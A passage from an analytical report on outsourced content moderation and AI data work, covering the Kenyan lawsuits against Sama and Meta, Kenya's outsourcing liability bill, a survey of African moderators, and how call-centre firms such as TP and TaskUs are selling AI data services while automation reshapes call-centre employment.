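None of the three companies now involved accepted responsibility for keeping the moderators in work. Sama had employed them but no longer had the contract. Meta still needed the moderation but said it had never employed them. Majorel had the contract but had not employed them either. When Airtel outsourced its Kenyan customer service, the staff moved to the new supplier with the work, though at lower pay, but Facebook's moderators did not move with theirs.

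The moderators allege in their lawsuit that Meta told Majorel not to hire anyone who had worked for Sama, according to another account by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. If so, Meta helped decide who could hold these jobs, which would weaken its argument that employment was a matter for its suppliers. If Meta gave no such instruction, the moderators may have lost their jobs because the new supplier preferred to choose its own staff.

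Short contracts made the transfer easier. Two officers of the African Content Moderators Union, Kauna Ibrahim Malgwi and Sonia Kgomo, lost their jobs at Sama shortly before their contracts were due to expire, when the project moved to Majorel. They regard the job losses as retaliation for speaking out. Companies can also end projects for commercial reasons, and a worker whose contract is near its end will find it hard to prove retaliation.

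In May 2023, more than 150 people who had worked on content for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance agreed to form a union. Sama had just left the moderation business, so a union limited to its workers would have had little to bargain over in moderation. A union that covers several suppliers has a better chance of still representing workers when the work moves from one supplier to another, although it still needs one of the companies to recognise it.

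### The Kenyan cases

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator from South Africa, sued Sama and Meta in May 2022 over working conditions. Another 43 moderators sued in March 2023 over the redundancies. Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no authority over a company not based in Kenya, and that the moderators were not its employees.

A court can decide that it has the power to hear a case against Meta without deciding that Meta employed the moderators. In April 2023 a judge ruled that the employment court could hear the unfair dismissal claims. According to an account published by Tech Policy Press, the court relied on the fact that the moderation took place in Kenya, through Sama. The court also ordered that the redundancies stop and the moderators' pay continue while the case went on, but according to the same account, Sama and Meta did not obey.

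Meta appealed and lost. In September 2024 Foxglove, a British legal group that supports the moderators, announced that 185 of them could take their case to trial, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre records. More than two years after Motaung first sued, the moderators had won the right to argue that Meta was responsible, but had not yet proved it. In November 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) still described the legal fight as a test of Meta's responsibility for people it had not formally employed.

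Other moderators have brought a claim over trauma and exploitation. Muthoni reports that 30 of them want 3.6 billion shillings (about $28 million) from Meta and Sama, or 120 million per moderator. By comparison, paying 3,000 workers Sama's minimum salary would cost about 1.1 billion shillings a year. The court may award much less than the moderators want, or nothing, but a supplier of Sama's size would struggle to pay the full claim without help. If the moderators win, whether they are paid in full may therefore depend on whether Meta is liable.

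Sama's office also mattered in a case brought by two Ethiopians and a Kenyan organisation, the Katiba Institute, who accuse Meta of amplifying hatred on Facebook during the 2020–2022 war in Tigray. Gathimba (2026) explains in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* that Meta wanted the case heard in the United States. Kenya's High Court let it proceed because Facebook's moderation centre was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners filed in December 2022. By Meta's account, Sama had stopped the work three months later. The case was due back in court on 12 November 2026 for a dispute over new evidence.

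A weakness of relying on a supplier's office to bring a client to court is that the link depends on when the petitioners file. Meta could not undo the link by moving its contract after they had filed, but someone who filed later would have needed another link, such as Majorel's work in Kenya.

### Who should answer for outsourced workers

After Sama gave up content moderation, it kept doing other work for Meta. In April 2026 Meta ended another major contract, and Sama announced it would cut 1,108 jobs in Nairobi, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). That was about a third of the Kenyan workforce Fairwork had counted the year before. Sama said it had tried to keep the contract. Its head in Kenya, Annepeace Alwala, rightly called changes in client programmes standard in the industry. The Indian call-centre company EXL Service, for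 example, cut most of the staff on its largest account within months of the client's bankruptcy in 2002.

Kenya's government wanted outsourcing jobs even before it drew up its first plan for call centres in 2007, and President William Ruto has promised a million jobs in digital services, so the government has reason to worry about lawsuits that might scare clients away. In December 2024 Ruto told Sama's representatives that the law had changed and nobody could take the company to court again. Sama had approached Ruto about its legal troubles, according to *Accordi poco trasparenti tra Nairobi e le big tech* (Otieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026), an investigation for the newspaper The Continent that also appeared in Italian.

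Parliament was still considering the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill in 2025, so the president's statement was premature. Fairwork warned that year that the bill could limit suppliers' liability for violating workers' rights. Thirty-five workers from the Africa Tech Workers movement challenged the bill in court. Kipruto reports in *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections* that gig workers asked for changes to three clauses they thought favoured foreign investors.

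In August 2026, Parliament approved amendments that shift liability differently. According to Otieno and colleagues, a supplier such as Sama must answer its workers' claims even if another company benefits from their work. This is worse for Sama than the protection Ruto had promised. Meta, or any other client outsourcing work to Kenya, would in effect escape liability. Otieno and colleagues do not report that the president had signed the amended bill by late October. Courts might have to decide whether the bill affects cases that moderators have already filed.

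Under a rule that names one responsible employer, workers would know whom to sue and would not spend two years arguing over whether a Kenyan court can hear a case against a foreign company. But the rule would place the liability on the supplier, which has less money and less control over the work than the client. A large claim could bankrupt the supplier while the client moved its contract elsewhere.

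allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the bill would also change the definition of an employee to cover people who work remotely for BPO companies, because the existing law assumed that employees had a physical workplace. This could help people who label data at home. It would do little for moderators who had to work in an office and already had employment contracts, since their difficulty was holding the client responsible.

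Meta moved one contract in 2023 and ended another in 2026, before parliament had settled whether clients could be liable for a supplier's staff. Such liability might well deter clients, but Kenya could protect them from lawsuits and still lose the work. In November 2026 the Oversight Lab, a Kenyan human rights group, called instead for compensation for data workers, investigations of the companies and stricter rules for the BPO industry.

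### What 81 workers reported

Pidoux and colleagues tried to find out how far these problems extended beyond one company. They identified 17 firms that do content moderation or annotation. Ten had active operations in Africa, with a presence in 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Six of the 17 had their headquarters in Africa, so foreign companies do not own the whole industry. The map relies on companies' websites and union members' knowledge. The figure of 43 countries is better evidence of where these firms operate than of where people do data work, because a firm may have an office in a country without doing data work there.

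Data work is also hard to count because companies can hide it inside a call-centre business. Some describe what they do only as "call centre services", and a worker whose contract says "customer service representative" may answer customers, label data and moderate posts in the same job. This overlap is some of the best evidence that AI work grew out of call centres, because the company, the job title and sometimes the worker's other duties stayed the same. The job title also makes it harder for workers to prove their data work experience to later employers.

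The researchers and the union then circulated a questionnaire, which 81 people answered. Respondents could skip any question, so the totals differ.

| Question | People who answered | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Length of contract | 63 | 15 under three months, 5 three to six months, 22 six to twelve months, 14 longer, 7 no contract |
| Daily hours in the contract | 61 | 27 more than eight hours |
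| Hours actually worked | 62 | 38 more than eight hours |
| Monthly pay | 58 | 47 earned $500 or less, 9 earned more, 2 did not say |

Kenya's average monthly earnings were $590. Most respondents earned less than that, though that average includes people in much more senior jobs. Pay varied most at Sama, which had some of the lowest-paid respondents and all nine who earned more than $500, perhaps because some were supervisors.

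Fourteen of the 15 people with contracts under three months had worked at Sama, which supports what Muldoon and colleagues had heard there. The survey is weaker evidence about the rest of the industry. Of the 66 people who gave their location, 62 were in Kenya. Seventy-eight of the 81 respondents were moderators, and the other three did only labelling. Sixty-seven no longer had a job when they answered. The union distributed the questionnaire through its network, so people with a grievance were probably more likely to receive it and reply.

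Seven respondents had worked at CloudFactory, too few to support any conclusion. The two who gave their pay earned less than $250 a month. The survey also cannot show whether Sama has improved, because many of its former moderators must have left by March 2023, before Fairwork's first assessment.

Pidoux and colleagues show that a group of workers at several companies had similar complaints, which makes it harder to blame them on one bad manager. They do not claim that their sample is representative or establish how common those complaints are across 43 countries.

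### Using European law to get a contract

Fairwork could examine Sama's contracts because Sama cooperated. Workers may not get that cooperation, and some did not have copies of the documents they had signed. Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, therefore used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's law on personal data, to obtain documents from moderators' employers in Kenya and Nigeria.

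The GDPR lets people ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to reply and can take two more months if the request is complicated. An employment contract names the worker and records pay and hours, so it contains personal data. Workers made formal requests, and companies handed over contracts and non-disclosure agreements that they had never given the workers.

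The researchers argue that the European law can help a worker in Nairobi if the supplier has a legal presence in the European Union or handles personal data that moves in or out of it. Large outsourcing companies often have European offices and clients, so the international structure that makes it difficult to sue Meta in Kenya can also give a Kenyan worker rights against a supplier in Europe.

The audit found that moderators' contracts did not tell them what the job involved. They had also signed strict confidentiality agreements without receiving a copy. Without one, a worker cannot easily check whether talking to a doctor, a union or a journalist would break the agreement, and may decide it is safest to say nothing. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 42 of 63 people complained of strict confidentiality agreements and 52 feared reprisals if they spoke up.

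The audit covers only four cases, and several of its researchers and union officers also worked on the survey. The documents are still stronger evidence than the survey answers because they came from the companies. Other workers could use the method if their employer has a connection with Europe, but after obtaining a document they would still need a court or regulator to act on it.

### Harm from outsourcing and harm from the content

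Sama stopped moderating content in March 2023, which helps to separate the harm done by disturbing content from the harm done by working conditions. Muldoon and colleagues arrived the following month, and Fairwork returned later. They interviewed some former moderators, but much of what they found concerned people labelling ordinary images. Those workers still had short contracts, unpaid overtime and unpaid waits between projects, and were afraid to complain, which disturbing content cannot have caused.

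Outsourcing is the more likely cause. Indian call-centre agents had worked extra hours to meet a client's targets, and Philippine agents had waited for new accounts. In both countries, clients could leave at short notice, and suppliers passed much of that risk on to their staff. Low pay is harder to attribute to outsourcing alone, because Sama paid more than many workers could earn elsewhere. Repetitive call-centre work had also caused mental exhaustion like that of the image annotators.

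Trauma from violent images sets content moderation apart from call-centre work, where agents could suffer abuse from customers but did not have to watch killings as part of the job. Tighanimine and colleagues cite a large body of research linking such material to mental illness among moderators. Moderators may also come from the places shown in the material they review. A man whom Hellerstein calls Wabe, who had taught science at a university in his home country, saw his friends' faces in this material a few weeks after he started at Sama. Ending outsourcing would not remove this danger, because Meta would still need moderators who knew the language and the conflict.

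Fifty-four of the survey's 63 respondents reported high emotional stress, but the survey does not show how much of moderators' distress comes from the images. Losing a job is also stressful, and the survey included only three labellers, too few to compare with the moderators.

Outsourcing can still make the effect of the images worse. One moderator described to the researchers working nine-hour days with breaks of no more than five minutes. Forty-seven respondents said they lacked psychological support. When the contract ends, someone who has become ill may lose both the job and any counselling that came with it. The client can save money by asking a supplier for more decisions per shift, while the supplier, the worker or the worker's family pays for treatment.

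If Meta were liable for moderators' illnesses, it would have a financial reason to limit how much violence each one sees and to pay for longer breaks and treatment. Under the amendments that Kenya's parliament approved, the supplier would have that reason instead, but it usually needs the client's permission to slow the work down.

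## Call-centre companies as sellers of AI data, 2023 to December 2026

TP (2026), the French call-centre company formerly called Teleperformance, reported revenue of €10.2 billion for 2025 and credited part of its growth to data services for AI. It has also absorbed Majorel, which took over Facebook's moderation in Kenya from Sama. Its competitors TaskUs, Concentrix and Telus Digital also sell data work. These companies openly sell both call-centre services and data work, whereas in Madagascar it was hard to tell which annotation companies had once run call centres.

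### What the companies offer

TP advertises data services ranging from collecting and labelling data to red teaming, in which people try to provoke a model into giving wrong or harmful answers so that its developer can correct them. One vice-president at TP is responsible for both these services and Trust & Safety, the industry's name for content moderation. In May 2026 TP extended its data services to eight Asian countries, including Japan, Indonesia and Vietnam. *TP expands AI data services across Asia-Pacific markets* (Tarre, 2026) links this to demand for systems trained in local languages.

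Concentrix advertises similar work on Amazon's cloud marketplace. Clients can order labelled images or have people rank a chatbot's answers. In preference ranking, a worker reads a question and two of the chatbot's answers, then picks the better one according to the client's guidelines. The developer uses many of these choices to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer, then adjusts the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly. Call-centre quality analysts had graded agents' answers in much the same way.

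Concentrix sets its prices partly by volume, language, service levels and where the work takes place. A company buying customer support from India in 2003 would have negotiated over much the same things.

### How large the data business is

TP's data services are growing fast, but outsiders cannot tell how large they are. TP (2025) described them as growing from a low base. TP's *2026 first half results* (2026) reported "strong double-digit growth", which could mean perhaps 20 percent or more, but gave no amount. In November, ABC Bourse's *TP (Ex Teleperformance)* (2026), an analysis on a French stock-market site, noted that the financial contribution of TP's new AI services was still unclear.

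ABC Bourse's *TP ajuste son objectif de chiffre d'affaires 2026* (2026) reports that TP's main division earned €2,194 million in the third quarter of 2026, down 1.0 percent from a year earlier after adjusting for exchange rates and acquisitions. Without content moderation, it would have grown by 2.9 percent. This implies that moderation brought in roughly €70 million to €85 million less than a year earlier, while the rest of the division brought in about €50 million to €60 million more. Some of that increase came from back-office work and customer support, so new data work has not yet made up for the lost moderation revenue.

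TaskUs (2026), an American outsourcing company that depends heavily on its Philippine and Indian operations, reported revenue of $314.7 million for the same quarter, up 5.4 percent. For the previous quarter, it reported growth of 25.8 percent in AI services and 6.4 percent in customer support, but gave no dollar amounts. Total revenue grew 5.0 percent that quarter, so moderation, the company's only other service line, must have grown more slowly or shrunk.

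If AI services made up 10 percent of revenue a year earlier and customer support 60 percent, moderation revenue fell by about 5 percent. If AI services made up 20 percent, with customer support unchanged, moderation revenue fell by about 20 percent. Either decline would be a sharp change from the last quarter of 2025, when TaskUs reported that moderation had grown by 18.2 percent.

Data work has not made either company more profitable overall. TaskUs's adjusted profit, which excludes interest, tax, depreciation and some one-off costs, fell from 22.1 percent of revenue in the second quarter of 2025 to 18.7 percent a year later. The profit margin of TP's main division fell from 11.0 percent in the first half of 2025 to 10.5 percent in the first half of 2026. These figures cover all services, so data work could still be more profitable than calls.

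TaskUs's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was equivalent to about $19,500 per employee a year. That is about 12 percent more than the $17,500 Kleibert found at Philippine voice companies in 2012, without adjusting for inflation. The comparison is rough because TaskUs also works in other countries, but moving into AI does not seem to have made its average employee's work much more valuable to clients.

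### Whether agents moved too

A call-centre company can sell data work without giving any of it to its agents. A site that switched from calls to annotation, or agents retrained for data work, would be good evidence that agents had moved, but neither TP nor TaskUs described such a case when announcing its 2026 results. TaskUs's workforce fell from 65,500 to 63,200 in the first half of 2026 while its AI services grew. It may have moved some agents into data work, but the totals don't show whether it did. The clearest evidence about individual workers is still the job titles in some Kenyan annotators' contracts.

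Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* follows people in middle-income countries who leave call centres for other jobs. Revelio compiles workforce data largely from online professional profiles. Half of these workers went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. Only 10.8 percent moved into technical support, customer success, or software and data jobs, where median pay was 7 to 13 percent higher. Annotators could fall into either group depending on their job titles, so these figures don't show how many agents became annotators.

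TP also looked for data workers outside its own call centres. According to TechIntelPro's *TP Bolsters TP.ai Data Services with Agents Only Acquisition*, TP bought Agents Only for its "on-demand, crowdsourced workforce". TP's deputy chief executive, Thomas Mackenbrock, expected the purchase to give TP people with the right specialist knowledge and let it start projects faster. Telus also offers tasks to individuals online. Dias (2026), in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*, found a task on Telus's platform that paid Egyptians $50 to record videos imitating security-camera footage.

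These companies have kept their clients and sales staff but find some of their workers the way Mechanical Turk does. TP grew out of a call-centre company, but a freelancer working for it may have no supervisor, shift or employment contract.

TP's employees may also have less outside support. TP's agreement on workers' rights with UNI Global Union ended on 31 May 2026. It had lasted three years, during which TP reached new local agreements in nine countries. UNI is the successor to FIET, the federation for which Pantin surveyed Caribbean typists in 1995. TP said it had wanted to renew the agreement but that UNI's recent positions had made this harder. It promised to keep its agreements with local unions and to set up international employee forums by the end of the year. TP will consult these forums, but its board will oversee them, so they will not have an independent union's power to refuse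 a deal.

### Almost 500 sellers and five large buyers

The call-centre multinationals have many competitors. Silva works for SOMO, a Dutch non-profit that studies multinational companies. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva found almost 500 companies active in AI data collection and labelling in Crunchbase, a business database. Each company counts equally in that total, whether it is a start-up with a few employees or a company the size of TP. A client that needs 2,000 supervised people next month would have far fewer suppliers to choose from.

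Estimates of the market's size are also uncertain. Arends (2026), in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, cites a market-research firm that valued the annotation and labelling market at $1.2 billion in 2024, less than a third of the estimate Tubaro cites for data services that year. The two firms may have counted different kinds of work.

Silva also used news reports, union statements and company publications to identify the suppliers of Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The five companies used at least 30 suppliers between them, including 18 for Amazon and 15 each for Google and Microsoft. Those three counts add up to 48, which means many suppliers must serve more than one of the five. Twenty of the 30 have their headquarters in the United States, but their workers may live elsewhere.

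A single client can provide between 14 and 48 percent of a supplier's revenue. The data company Appen got about 30 percent of its revenue from Google, which ended the contract in 2024. Appen then cut costs by $13.5 million and laid off at least 100 employees. In 2023, American workers on the Google contract had won a pay rise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to work more efficiently and was moving the work to new suppliers. The timing makes it plausible that the pay rise contributed to Google's decision, but does not prove it.

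In June 2025 Meta announced that it would buy 49 percent of Scale AI. Google, which reportedly provided about 20 percent of Scale's revenue, left to keep its plans from Meta, not because of Scale's workers' pay or performance. A month later Scale cut 200 employees and 500 contractors. TaskUs also depends on a large client. In the second quarter of 2026 its total revenue grew by only 5.0 percent, although its other clients increased their spending by around 15 percent, so its largest client must have spent less.

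All this supports Milberg and Winkler's argument that buyers keep many suppliers competing.

### What AI does to the remaining calls

AI is also changing the call-centre work these companies still depend on. According to Revelio Labs, TaskUs's chief executive has said that agentic AI, which can take actions such as issuing refunds, could cut customer-support costs by 25 to 50 percent. In CNA's *Outsourcing jobs in Philippines and India come under threat* (2026), a Filipino agent named Ponce says an AI assistant deals with some customers before they reach a person, "leaving us with no tasks to work on". Ponce had also heard that people in chat support had lost their jobs.

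A chatbot usually takes the easy questions first. Suppose the 100 agents in the earlier example answer 6,800 calls a shift, half taking four minutes and half taking eight, for an average of six. If a chatbot takes over all the four-minute calls, the other 3,400 still need 27,200 minutes of work, or about 67 agents. Halving the number of calls therefore reduces the number of agents needed by only a third.

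The average call now takes eight minutes. If the client keeps its old six-minute limit, every agent will exceed it, although nobody is working more slowly. Agents also lose the easy calls that gave them a rest between difficult ones.

Who gains from the 33 lost jobs depends on who owns the chatbot and how the client pays. As before, an agent costs the supplier $20 a shift, and the client pays 60 cents a call or 10 cents a minute.

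| | Client pays the supplier | Agents cost | Left for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | $4,080 | $2,000 | $2,080 |
| Client's chatbot, price per call | $2,040 | $1,340 | $700 |
| Client's chatbot, price per minute | $2,720 | $1,340 | $1,380 |
| Supplier's chatbot, 60 cents per solved problem | $4,080 | $1,340 | $2,740 |

Whoever owns the chatbot has to pay for the software. A supplier still has a strong reason to offer its own and charge for solved problems, because it loses revenue if the client installs one first. As with shorter calls, the client can ask for a lower price when the contract comes up for renewal. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports that clients increasingly pay for results instead of hours. By September 2026, TP had about 1,400 projects that used AI, and more than 35 percent of its clients used at least one of its AI products.

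Other software helps agents instead of replacing them, for example by suggesting what to say while the customer is talking. In a 2023 study cited by Fortune (2026), an assistant of this kind raised support agents' productivity by 14 percent. At that rate, 88 agents could do the work of 100. The client or supplier could use the gain to shorten queues, cut staff or raise targets.

Software can also score every call. In the Indian call centre that Datta studied, human analysts marked 12 calls per agent each month, less than 1 percent of the 1,360 an agent would handle in 20 shifts of 68 calls each. A program that transcribes each call and checks it against the same list can mark all 1,360. This could be fairer, because one bad call would no longer pull down a month's score. But if the program misjudges 2 percent of calls, it will give each agent about 27 wrong marks a month, and a supervisor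 who trusts the score may never listen to those calls.

Clients can also monitor a supplier's workers automatically, through software that the supplier may be unable to switch off. Sama had told Fairwork that it no longer monitored screens, but a Kenyan data worker told Arends that Meta's own system was still recording bathroom breaks and productivity there in April 2026.

Recorded calls could help train the systems that replace agents. An AI support assistant typically learns from past conversations, which call centres have stored for decades. Developers can also use the centres' quality scores to choose which answers the assistant should imitate. An experienced agent's best calls can help a newcomer or a chatbot even after the agent has left. Whether a company uses recordings this way depends on its contracts, since they often belong to the client and contain customers' personal details.

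Content moderation is a clearer case. Platforms train their filters on moderators' decisions, and TP attributes its falling moderation revenue to faster automation and stronger competition. So some moderators have probably helped build the software that took over their work. Platforms may also have decided to check fewer posts, so automation may not explain the whole decline.

### Fewer agents worldwide, more in the Philippines

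In October 2026 Revelio Labs reported that global call-centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. It had fallen year on year in each of the previous eight quarters, but in none of the earlier readings, which went back to 2009. The decline began in rich countries.

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, had come to a very different conclusion that summer. Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore workers* that Slok used figures from the Philippine industry association to show that call-centre employment in the Philippines had nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million. Slok attributes this to the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed in 1865 that more efficient steam engines had increased the use of coal. If AI makes each call cheaper, companies may buy so many more calls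 that they need more agents.

Both sets of figures could be right. Suppose the world had 10 million agents, 4 million of them in rich countries. If rich countries lost 20 percent of their agents (800,000) and other countries gained 4.5 percent (270,000), the total would fall by 5.3 percent, even though most agents worked in countries where the industry was growing. The real pattern is less simple, because Revelio found that call-centre employment had stalled or declined in middle-income countries too. Employment in the Philippines could still have grown while it fell in others.

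The definitions also differ. Everest Group, a research company, counted 1.51 million people at Philippine call-centre companies in 2023. Nearshore Americas reports the industry association's 2025 figure as 1.90 million for the whole outsourcing industry, including back offices and software. Slok's 2 million is much closer to this broader count, so it probably includes many people who do not answer calls.

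| Source | Who is counted | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Revelio Labs | Call-centre workers worldwide | 5.3% below the December 2023 peak |
| Rogelberg, citing Slok | Philippine workers described as call-centre staff | Nearly doubled from 2016 to 2025, to 2 million |
| Everest Group | Staff of Philippine call-centre companies | 1.51 million in 2023, up 9.4% in a year |
| Nearshore Americas | The whole Philippine outsourcing industry | 1.90 million in 2025, with slowing growth |

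The period also matters, because most of the years between 2016 and 2025 came before companies could buy a capable chatbot. Philippine outsourcing employment grew by 8.2 percent in 2023 and 4.4 percent in 2025, and the association forecast 3.6 percent for 2026. It had hoped for 2.5 million workers by 2028, but in August 2026 it lowered this to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. The low end of that range is below the number employed in 2025.

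Official counts may miss some job losses. Philippine employers can keep staff "floating" for up to six months before they have to dismiss them. Nearshore Americas reports allegations that the American company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 agents after losing a contract with Verizon, and that the Indian company Wipro did it to about 400. These agents make up about 0.1 percent of the industry's workforce, so it would take many more such cases to turn the reported growth into a decline.

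Slok also points out that between 2021 and July 2026 unemployment fell from 9 to about 5 percent in the Philippines and from about 7 to 6 percent in India. This is weak evidence about call centres, partly because the pandemic was still keeping unemployment high in 2021. The Philippine labour force also has roughly 50 million people, so if the outsourcing industry lost 5 percent of its jobs and none of those workers found another, unemployment would rise by only about 0.2 percentage points. In India the effect would be even smaller.

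Companies may be moving existing jobs to the Philippines, so growth there does not prove Jevons paradox. Rogelberg cites monthly wages of about $243 to $1,948 for Filipino agents and an average of $2,866 for American ones, so clients still have a strong reason to move. TP has repeatedly named faster offshoring as a drag on its revenue, since it earns less for the same work when the agents are in a cheaper country. In the first half of 2026 it reported strong results in India, rapid growth in Egypt and good growth in sub-Saharan Africa.

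AI may encourage this relocation. Earlier research on eBay, described in Fortune, found that automatic translation of listings raised international exports by 17.5 percent. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, thinks something similar may now be happening with labour, because AI makes it easier to work across languages. Software that helps agents understand and answer foreign customers could reduce the advantage of countries that built their industry on English or French. Clients could then choose among more countries, which would help newcomers find work but put pressure on Philippine wages.

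If the number of calls were growing fast enough to outweigh automation, global employment should rise as well. The decline in Revelio's data therefore fits relocation better than Jevons paradox. But the data may undercount agents without online profiles, who may be more common in the countries where the industry is growing.

The World Bank found a more gradual change among Philippine companies that export digital services. Two-thirds said they were adopting AI, but only a quarter had seen a change in the structure of their jobs, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global success* (2025). The bank still considered the country's risk of losing jobs to AI unusually high for its income level. Companies may need time to redesign their work, or they may shrink through attrition. When agents leave as often as they did in India, an employer can cut its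 staff quickly by hiring fewer people.

### Experts and the old call-centre countries

As models have improved, developers have started looking for people who can judge a legal argument or a medical diagnosis. Privacy International's *Humans in the AI loop* points out that expert and general labellers do technically the same kind of work, but specialist tasks may require more knowledge. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, who lived in Brighton, England, and was about to start a doctorate in literature. In December 2024, while looking for extra income, he saw an online advertisement for work training language models for an American company.

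John's case shows that data work can go to a rich country, but it doesn't show that the work left a poorer one. Data work in rich countries is not always well paid. AWU-CWA, a union, and TechEquity, an advocacy group, surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and found that the poor conditions reported in poorer countries were widespread there. In Dublin, workers at Covalen, which does AI training and other work for Meta, went on strike in January 2026 for better pay and union recognition. No source compares the number of expert trainers by country over time, so it is too early to say that demand for them has moved data work away from India, Kenya or the Philippines.

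The need for expertise alone gives clients little reason to avoid these countries. India and the Philippines have doctors, lawyers and engineers who earn less than those in Britain, and a platform can recruit them directly. But qualifications do not guarantee expert pay, as Venezuelan graduates had found on the platforms. AFP (2025) interviewed Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan living in Colombia who worked for five labelling platforms and earned between 5 and 25 US cents a task.

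Demand for experts probably threatens the call-centre way of organising work more than it threatens the countries that host call centres. A supplier with a building in Manila can train 1,000 graduates there to follow the same labelling guide. But the building is of little use if the client wants 30 heart specialists for a month, because the specialists have other jobs and live in different cities. TP's purchase of a freelance network suits this kind of order. If suppliers recruit more of their data workers through such networks, countries could keep much of the work but lose the supervised jobs and steady wages that made outsourcing attractive to their governments.

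Local knowledge also keeps some work in particular places. TP cannot easily have one office in the Philippines check Japanese, Thai and Vietnamese. This gives countries without a large call-centre industry a way into data work, but not necessarily higher pay. Dias found a project that asked people in six countries for ten photographs and ten short videos of their identity documents. Americans received $25, Brazilians $9, and Indians, Filipinos and Mexicans $7. Indian workers were not competing with Americans for the task, since an American could not supply an Indian's passport, but the buyer still paid them less, presumably because it expected people in India to accept $7.
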